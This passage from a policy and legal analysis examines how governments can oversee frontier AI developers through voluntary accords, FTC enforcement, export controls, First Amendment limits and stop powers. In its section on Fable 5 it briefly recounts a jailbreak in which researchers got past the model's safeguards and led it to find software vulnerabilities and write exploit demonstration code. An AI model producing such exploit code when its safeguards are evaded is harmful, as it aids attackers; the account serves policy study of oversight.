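The companies later made more precise promises at the December meeting that set the deadlines for auditors and minimum controls. According to CNA, they also agreed that by the end of the year they would form the internal teams and announce how they would put the controls in place. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor if the company names one, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to aim for a meeting.

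### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary AI commitments from tech companies, and Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* argued that the FTC could enforce them under this power. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. It judges a statement by the overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so a few cautious words do not necessarily protect a company. State attorneys general have similar powers.

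The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the same route for the Joint Commitment and sees the commitment's combination of flexible promises and public enforcement as one of its strengths. If the example company had signed, then told customers in January that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had not hired one, that would be a fairly ordinary deception case. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to their choice.

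The case becomes much harder if the company hires a friendly auditor who asks easy questions. The company has done roughly what it promised, and the FTC cannot add a standard of independence that the promise lacked. The company could also openly withdraw from the accord without deceiving anyone. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, and the company faces heavy penalties if it violates that order. In the bargaining model, the FTC's power discourages a company from lying about a safeguard but does little to make it accept one.

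There are also political doubts. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, says the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has made clear that President Trump decides what the agency does, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. Still, deception is the legal theory the current FTC is most willing to use. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them.

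The FTC's investigation of AI developers began weeks before the accord was signed and concerns the companies' earlier conduct, so it does not test the argument. The accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December, and a case over missing them could hardly begin before 2027.

### Who is in the room

Private talks favour the companies that take part. Over time a regulator may adopt those companies' view of the problem and write rules that suit them, which critics call regulatory capture. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended when officials presented the unpublished American review framework in August 2026. Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, so makers of open models do not know whether they could get the same approval.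 The exclusion also spares them the review, which may benefit some of them.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar charge against the Joint Commitment. It claims that every signatory already operated the four layers, and that if Congress later made them law, the six companies would have written the rules in advance while their competitors paid to catch up. The bargaining model predicts the first half of this claim at q = 0, where a company signs only what already suits it. But that half is probably too strong. In December the signatories were still agreeing to form the internal teams and hire the auditors, which suggests some had work left to do.

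According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC Chair Ferguson questioned the sincerity of developers that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to development. A joint slowdown might reduce a real danger and also protect the leading companies from competition, and officials who hear only from those companies would struggle to judge the size of each effect.

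The leading developers need to be involved because they know the systems and would have to apply the safeguards. Most proposals would also open the process to others. De Mooy wants a written explanation for each decision, tied to published standards, and a right of appeal to another government authority. She also wants yearly figures published on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If officials stopped reporting, the scheme would eventually expire unless Congress renewed it. Technical findings could stay classified.

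Negotiations also need published minutes of each meeting, listing who attended, what each side proposed and what the company refused, with the dangerous details removed. The minutes would expose favours to particular firms. They would also mean that the company could lose customers over a refusal, which cannot happen if the refusal stays secret.

The other is a seat for people who would be harmed. In the August example, that might be a company such as Hugging Face, whose systems an escaped agent could attack, along with an independent security researcher. The White House task force is due to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that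 the task force has also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The consultations and the study will inform general policy, but neither gives outsiders a say in an agreement with a particular developer.

Under European competition law, the Commission publishes a summary of a company's proposed commitments and gives rivals and customers at least a month to comment before making the commitments binding. Article 93(3) of the AI Act contains no such step. The Commission could adopt it voluntarily for models already on the market, where a month's delay is usually tolerable. For talks about a training run, the comment period would have to be limited to a week, and those commenting might need security clearance and might have to promise not to use what they learned in their own business.

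## The legal power to impose these duties

The American government can already demand documents about a training run under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. It would need a new statute to make a company wait before training, answer officials' advice or negotiate, except through its own contracts. American states and the EU can require companies that operate or sell there to file documents. Federal and state laws must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak.

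### The Defense Production Act

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the Act lets the president obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer it. The power covers written reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony. Officials can use it to study whether American industry can support national defence. They must first define the purpose of the inquiry and check that they cannot get reliable data elsewhere.

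In July 2028, the Commerce Department could therefore ask the example company how large its August run will be, who can access the weights and what the results of tests on earlier models were. Officials could also question an executive under oath, but they could not delay the run or make the company consider their advice. The Act also keeps most answers confidential, which makes it a poor basis for public reports.

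The maximum fine for not answering is $10,000, which would pay for six minutes of the example run. The DPA Modernization Act, a bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would raise the maximum to $100,000, which would pay for one hour.

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times since 1950 and let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. In September 2026 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December in a stopgap budget law, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap until 31 March. The powers will expire on 11 December unless that stopgap or another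 law specifically extends them.

The information power might survive a lapse for two years, because the section that creates it allows its use for that long after the Act ceases to be in effect. But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that are exempt from the expiry date, and this one is not among them. A company questioned during a lapse could refuse to answer and argue that the power had ended. One of the four exempt sections allows companies to make voluntary agreements to cooperate for national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. It could support talks between developers and officials, but it cannot force anyone to attend.

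Critics also doubt that AI safety, the subject of the Biden administration's 2024 survey, belongs under the Act. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise favoured industries. His complaint concerns subsidies, but it also applies to surveys, because counting every important technology as defence would let the president question almost any company on almost any subject.

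The Defense Production Act (DPA) defines national defense to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Questions about stolen model weights or a model's ability to attack a power grid fit that definition well, but a question about whether a chatbot gives politically biased answers does not. The DPA Modernization Act would extend the temporary powers to 2031 and add public health emergencies to the definition. It would also set up a subcommittee to study AI and other new technologies, but the definition would still not mention AI.

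A company challenging a new survey would probably cite *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. But that law did not mention tariffs, while the Defense Production Act expressly allows the president to require reports. The company would have a better chance of defeating one badly chosen question than the whole survey.

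### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. Giving a foreign engineer access to a model's weights might count as an export, but training the model in an American data centre is not in itself one. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

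A licence requirement gives the department a veto over exports, but the department can also impose lighter duties. For many encryption products, the exporter sends the department technical details and may begin exporting to most countries 30 days later. A similar rule could let a developer offer a new model abroad 30 days after filing its test results. The filing would come too late to affect training, and the rule would not cover a model used only by Americans in the United States.

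Developers would find such a rule hard to challenge because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies generally use to sue agencies over unreasonable decisions. They could still bring constitutional claims. The department can also act quickly. Its June 2026 order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

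This reserve power affects the voluntary review of new models that Trump set up the same month. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. That would have required a statute, because an executive order alone cannot create new duties for private companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the voluntary framework as licensing in practice. A company that takes part only because it fears an export order has no formal decision to challenge in court.

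| Duty on the developer | Federal power without a new act, outside government contracts |
|---|---|
| Report planned runs and test results in confidence | Defense Production Act, while in force |
| File before offering a model abroad | Export control law |
| Publish a safety framework | None |
| Wait 30 days before training | None |
| Consider officials' advice and reply with reasons | None |
| Negotiate in good faith | None |

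Congress could impose all six duties under its power to regulate interstate commerce. The House text of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as a company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", presumably to make that basis clear. Under the bill, the under secretary would have to publish every proposed regulation and consider public comments. The minimum requirements for safety frameworks would be due within 180 days, enough time for the example company to complete four 45-day runs. If Congress listed the questions for a pre-training notice in the statute, the notice would not have to wait for regulations.

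### The First Amendment argument

A developer could challenge any of these laws as compelled speech. The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A law that makes a company write a report makes it speak.
2. If the speech is commercial and the required information is factual and uncontroversial, the duty need only be reasonably related to a legitimate public interest and not unduly burdensome. This lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements.
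3. If the speech is commercial but the information goes beyond uncontroversial facts, the duty must directly advance a substantial interest and be no broader than that interest requires.
4. If the speech is not commercial, as when a company must give its opinion on a disputed public question, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws pass this test, called strict scrutiny.

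Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how much depends on the classification. The law challenged in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required companies to write a report before offering the public a new online service that children were likely to use. The report had to address whether the design could expose children to harmful content, and the company had to plan how to reduce the risks it found. The court held that this duty probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on what content might harm children and pressured them to censor it.

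*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made large social media companies report to the state twice a year on their terms of service. The companies had to state whether they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. California argued that it was only asking companies to describe policies they already had. The court disagreed, because a company that explains what it considers hate speech takes a position on a political controversy. It held that these parts of the law would probably fail strict scrutiny.

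### Risk assessments, confidential filings and meetings

The planned compute, the location of the chips and the earlier test scores in the example company's notice are facts about a product and how the company makes it, so a court would probably apply the lenient test to them. But a statement that the next model has a 2% chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe is a forecast on which experts disagree. The company could argue that a duty to publish such a number resembles the one in *NetChoice*.

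California could reasonably reply that the reports in *NetChoice* concerned lawful material that users wanted to read, whereas a test of whether a model can break into a computer network concerns what a product can do. But some AI risks arise from text, such as instructions for making a pathogen, and those risks are more comparable to harmful content. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably protects text that people use language models to create.

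SB 53's safety framework requirement is also open to a First Amendment challenge, because it makes a developer explain how it sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. After *X Corp.*, California cannot assume that a company's description of its own policy is purely factual. It could still argue that a threshold for hacking ability is an engineering standard rather than a political opinion. A law would be easier to defend if it required a company to report what tests it ran, the results and what it did next, but not whether the model is acceptably safe.

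Keeping reports confidential gives a reporting requirement only limited legal protection. The court in *NetChoice* objected to the required reports even though they were exempt from public disclosure. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors in confidence. That case concerned freedom of association, which a list of chips does not threaten. But the Court also noted that the state collected the names from every charity and rarely used them to start investigations. California should expect a similar complaint about SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal-deployment risk, because the law does not require officials to review them.

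A duty to meet is easier to defend because attending a meeting is mainly conduct, and the company chooses what it says. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold federal funds from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. The schools had to send emails and post notices about the recruiters' visits, but the Court treated this speech as incidental to a rule about conduct. American employers have also had to bargain with unions since the 1930s. A duty to meet would be much harder to defend if the company had to sign a joint statement endorsing the regulator's view of the danger.

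Requiring a company to reply to advice in writing carries more legal risk than requiring it to attend a meeting, but less than requiring a risk assessment. The company must give reasons, but it can choose them, and one may be that a safeguard costs too much. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by letting the company answer each point briefly and by keeping the replies confidential.

### Rulings since 2024

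Later cases suggest that courts accept factual disclosures about algorithms. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed retailers' challenge to a state law requiring shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The judge applied the lenient test, although the retailers argued that the notice would make harmless discounts look sinister. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend a law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The developer xAI had argued that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. That early ruling does not settle whether the law is valid.

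A dispute over climate reports in California is a closer parallel to catastrophic-risk assessments. One state law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires companies to report how climate change threatens their finances. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the financial-risk law while it considered an appeal, but left the emissions law in force. That would fit a distinction between forecasts and measurements, but the court gave no reasons, and it may have suspended only the financial-risk law because those reports were due first.

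### Whether leaving out the veto helps in court

A law without a veto avoids most claims of prior restraint, which is a government order that blocks speech before anyone hears it. Courts distrust such orders more than punishments afterwards. Mark and Scher discuss two proposals that would raise the problem. The first would let the government classify AI research as secret, which they think a court would presume unconstitutional unless publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The second would require approval before a company trains or releases a model, which they expect courts to permit if the law includes procedural safeguards. In older censorship cases, these safeguards were short deadlines and quick access to a judge.

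Developers' First Amendment protection depends on whether software counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court sided with him, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that source code could be protected speech because people can read it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the opinion is not binding. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, a developer would have a weak claim against a ban on releasing weights, and leaving out the government veto would bring less legal benefit than it first appears.

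A waiting period is a partial restraint. A 30-day wait before release would delay publication, but its fixed end makes it much easier to defend than an approval rule. If the wait came before training instead, it would delay a computation, and the company could still publish whatever it liked about its plans.

Leaving out the veto also weakens due process claims. Due process requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, and a licence can be property in this sense. If a statute entitled the example company to train its model once it had met ten conditions, officials who refused permission would probably have to give reasons and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher regard the due process risk as negligible for approval rules, but advise legislators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Under a process duty,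 the company never needs permission, so it can claim a fair hearing only before a fine, or before officials treat its notice as incomplete and delay the run.

The compelled-speech claim remains in full without a government veto, because the law still makes the company write. The claim may even be slightly stronger. An approval authority can explain that it needs a report to decide whether to approve a model, while a regulator without a veto has to show another use for the report. It could use the report to warn the company, provide security help, or open an investigation. A law that provides for none of these uses is the easiest to challenge.

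Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could disclose safety data that a pesticide maker had submitted after Congress warned companies about disclosure. The company had accepted that condition in exchange for permission to sell its product. A process duty gives the developer no such permission, so a developer would have a better claim for compensation if the government published its secrets. Redactions and confidential filing largely solve this problem.

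### State laws and Washington's attempts to stop them

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place clearly excessive burdens on national trade. SB 53 applies the same rules to developers in California and Texas. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. A state law is therefore not invalid merely because it makes companies change what they do in other states.

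The farms in that case wanted to sell in California. A California rule that made a Texan company wait before training a model in Texas, for use only in Texas, would be much harder to defend. States can more easily defend a duty that depends on a company's offices in the state or on its offering a model there, which favours reports at release over waiting periods before training.

Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, though the commission's power over AI developers is doubtful.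 The order does not itself cancel any state law, which would take a federal statute, a valid regulation under one, or a court ruling.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law the following month. The equal-protection argument would be of little use against SB 53, because a duty to report stolen weights or dangerous capabilities does not require a company to treat people differently.

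Political pressure has also worked before a bill became law. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader in February 2026 to oppose it. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

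Only Congress can settle the matter for the whole country, and it has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The narrower section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave state rules protecting minors in place. HB 286 was mostly about those subjects. The list does not clearly cover a state duty to consult before training, though a developer would argue that it counts as risk transparency.

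The proposal in Trahan's summary of 19 November 2026 would turn this limit into a federal floor, so states could keep or pass more protective laws. A state deadline of 24 hours for incident reports would clearly be more protective than the bill's 72 hours. A state rule that asks for different information in a different format would be harder to classify, so developers might still face the patchwork they complain about. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimates that overriding state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

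In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze in another House draft, warning that companies would use it in court against state measures. A federal floor would reduce that danger, but companies could still sue over which laws were more protective. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

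### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. For most of the AI Act, it relied on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules to improve the internal market. If France required a notice before training and Germany required an audit at release, a developer selling in both countries would face two sets of rules, an obstacle that a single EU law would remove.

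Article 114 lets the EU regulate a danger only through a law that improves the internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising, because parts of it did nothing to help trade or remove distortions of competition. But if a law does improve the market, public safety can determine what it requires. The EU's power would be weakest over a model that a company keeps for its own research, because that model never enters the market.

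EU laws must also be proportionate, meaning suitable for their aim and no more burdensome than necessary. A filing duty passes this test more easily than an approval rule because it interferes less with the business. The European courts usually give legislators wide discretion over technical and economic choices. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its status as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act. The court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but held that legislators could reasonably treat platforms with more than 45 million EU users as a source of systemic risk. A developer objecting to the 10^25 threshold would face the same reasoning, although compute measures public exposure less directly than user numbers do.

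The AI Act applies to a company anywhere in the world that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Before doing so, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there to keep documents and deal with the AI Office. A developer in Texas may have to notify the Commission about a training run in Texas if it intends to sell the model in Europe. The Commission could enforce a fine most easily against a company with European subsidiaries or revenue. A company with neither could ignore the Act if it stayed out of the EU market.

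The UK Parliament could impose any of these duties by statute, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, including freedom of expression, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it, so the obstacle is political. No British statute requires developers to give notice of training runs. The nearest existing duty, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, requires buyers to notify the government before acquiring control of certain AI companies. Ministers can block these acquisitions, but the duty does not apply to a company training its own model.

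## What happens when a developer refuses

Suppose that in July 2028 the regulator advises the example company to pause its August run halfway for extra security tests. The company, which filed its notice on time, reads the advice, replies that a pause would cost too much, and starts training on 3 August. Under a process duty, the company has complied with the law, but a rival that plans a run of the same size and sends the regulator nothing has broken it.

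### Going ahead against advice

The regulator cannot fine the example company for rejecting the advice. It might have a case against the company if its reply contained a false statement or the run broke a promise in its own safety framework. Otherwise, the only result of the refusal is a written record of it.

Customers may react to the refusal if the regulator can publish its advice. If the advice stays confidential, the record matters mainly in court, where the July letter would help an injured person prove that the company knew of the danger. The letter might also support punitive damages, which many states reserve for defendants who disregarded a serious danger they knew about.

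The company's reply can help its defence. If it explained that it would test a saved copy of the model while training continued, a jury might find that reasonable. The company therefore has reason to think the reply through and to have its lawyers write it.

All this pressure depends on whether the kind of incident the regulator warned about happens and someone traces it to the model. If thieves copy the half-trained weights and nobody connects them to a later attack, the company faces no consequences for refusing.

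### Not filing at all

The regulator has to discover the rival's run before it can seek a fine or, under some laws, a court order requiring the rival to file. The table assumes that the rival has annual revenue of $20 billion, sells in Europe, and withholds one required document throughout its 45 days of pre-training. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, the chips for those 45 days cost $108 million.

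| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Share of the run's chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | 0.9% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $45 million, at $1 million a day | 0.2% | 42% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million, at 3% of turnover | 3% | More than five times the cost |

The company would earn back the Californian fine in less than half an hour. The federal fine of $1 million a day is more serious, but it is still less than the $2.4 million a day that idle chips would cost. If a law made the company wait before training and it could not use its chips for other work, it would save money by starting early and paying the fine. The European maximum is large enough to deter almost anyone, but the Commission must set each fine in proportion to the seriousness and length of the infringement, and the EU's courts can reduce it.

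Sending a document takes little effort, so even a small fine should persuade most companies. A company that still refuses probably has something to hide or thinks the law is invalid. A court order is more useful than a fine against such a company. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the federal attorney general, and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, ask for an injunction. A company that defied the injunction would be in contempt of court, and a judge could keep raising the fines until it obeyed. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties, though California could probably seek an order under its Unfair Competition Law, which it has already used against OpenAI.

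Once the rival had filed, it could go ahead like the example company.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Even if a law gives the government no veto, the government may still be able to block a model under other laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, although no American statute required approval for their release.

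Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

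The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). If so, Anthropic went ahead against advice, as the example company does with its August run. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was minor, that the government offered only verbal evidence of it, and that other public models could find the same flaws.

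On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Gizmodo reported that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the licence requirement as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

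The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The suspension may not have removed much danger. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the results. It also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely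 strong.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to the safeguards on those models, before broad release.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

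The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says that a letter from Lutnick reportedly records that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. The government thus obtained promises of notification and consultation from one developer by first stopping its product. No statute defines what these promises require of Anthropic, and its competitors are not under the same obligations.

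### Whether the order was lawful

Export law lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by confidential letter that it needs a licence, without first proposing a rule and taking public comments. Bloomberg published the letter Anthropic received on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

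It is harder to say whether someone who uses a model has received an export. A user in Paris can get an answer from a model while its weights stay on a server in the United States. The rule on sharing technology with foreign nationals in the United States may not cover this either. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

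The government could reply that users can distil a model's abilities from enormous numbers of its answers, as Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the rules on foreign nationals in the United States still exclude the finished program. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing a finished program a release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a chatbot one.

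Rozenshtein thinks the government has a plausible case on another ground. A model's answer could be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to build, say, a hacking tool. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them. He notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

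A software company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide. A developer can therefore lose nearly three weeks of sales to such an order without learning whether it was legal.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was next, and it complied. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, while most of Anthropic's customers were still waiting for Fable 5.

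Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access, and that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government was approving it "customer by customer". OpenAI publicly presented the arrangement as voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. General release was set for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one. The official was right that the law did not require one. But the Fable 5 order was two weeks old, and OpenAI may have cooperated because it thought resisting would be worse, as De Mooy suspects. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI with a similar order.

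### When a filing becomes an approval

China is an example of how a filing system can come to require approval. As written, its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms were closer to a notification requirement than to a licensing one. A company whose service could influence public opinion had to register the algorithm within ten working days after the service began. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then had 30 working days to register a complete filing.

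The 2023 rules on generative AI kept the registration duty and added a security assessment. In practice, companies waited for clearance before launching. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the regulator cleared it. A technical standard published in February 2024 gave officials specific criteria to check. Companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed registration.

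The number of services that failed would be better evidence, but the regulator publishes only the ones that passed. China's cabinet, the State Council, recognised the general problem in 2022, when it told agencies to root out disguised licensing, including cases where officials use a "filing" to make people obtain approval before they act. The AI rules were never a pure notice system, because the security assessment gave officials a reason to judge the product. Chinese companies also have little hope of defeating the regulator in court. A democracy with stronger courts might resist the drift from notice to licensing for longer, but a loose test of whether a filing is complete would allow it there too.

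Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days. If it did not act before the review period ended, the company could start production. To restrict a chemical it lacked data on, the EPA had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. If the company objected, the EPA had to ask a court for an injunction.

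The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals for review since 1979. The reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for just over 3,500 of them, or 11%. Only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data, so the reviewing agency usually had to find evidence of risk without it before the deadline.

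Congress reversed the default in 2016. The EPA must now decide on every notice, and the manufacturer cannot start until it does. If the agency misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee but the chemical stays off the market. The EPA has said that before the change it made formal safety decisions on only about 20% of submissions. Reviews became slower after the change. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency was finishing fewer than 10% of them within 90 days, and blamed staffing gaps.

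| | Before 2016 | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| If the EPA says nothing | The company may start after the review period | The company must wait |
| Notices that get a formal decision | About 20% | All |
| Who suffers from a shortage of EPA staff | People exposed to an unexamined chemical | The manufacturer |

An AI regulator would face the same choice, but with far fewer notices. Under the old law, the EPA received notices for well over a thousand new chemicals a year, so it had to let most through with little scrutiny. A regulator reviewing a dozen training runs could study each closely and would find it easier to delay one.

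### The stop powers on offer

Several laws and proposals would let someone openly halt a model. They differ in how much the government has to prove and in whether a judge sees the case before or after the model stops.

Article 93(1) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, so compliance is not voluntary. It can request risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no separate test for a recall, though general EU law requires it to be proportionate.

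Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power after an incident. In October 2026 Reuters, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic had pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has published another design in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*.

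| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
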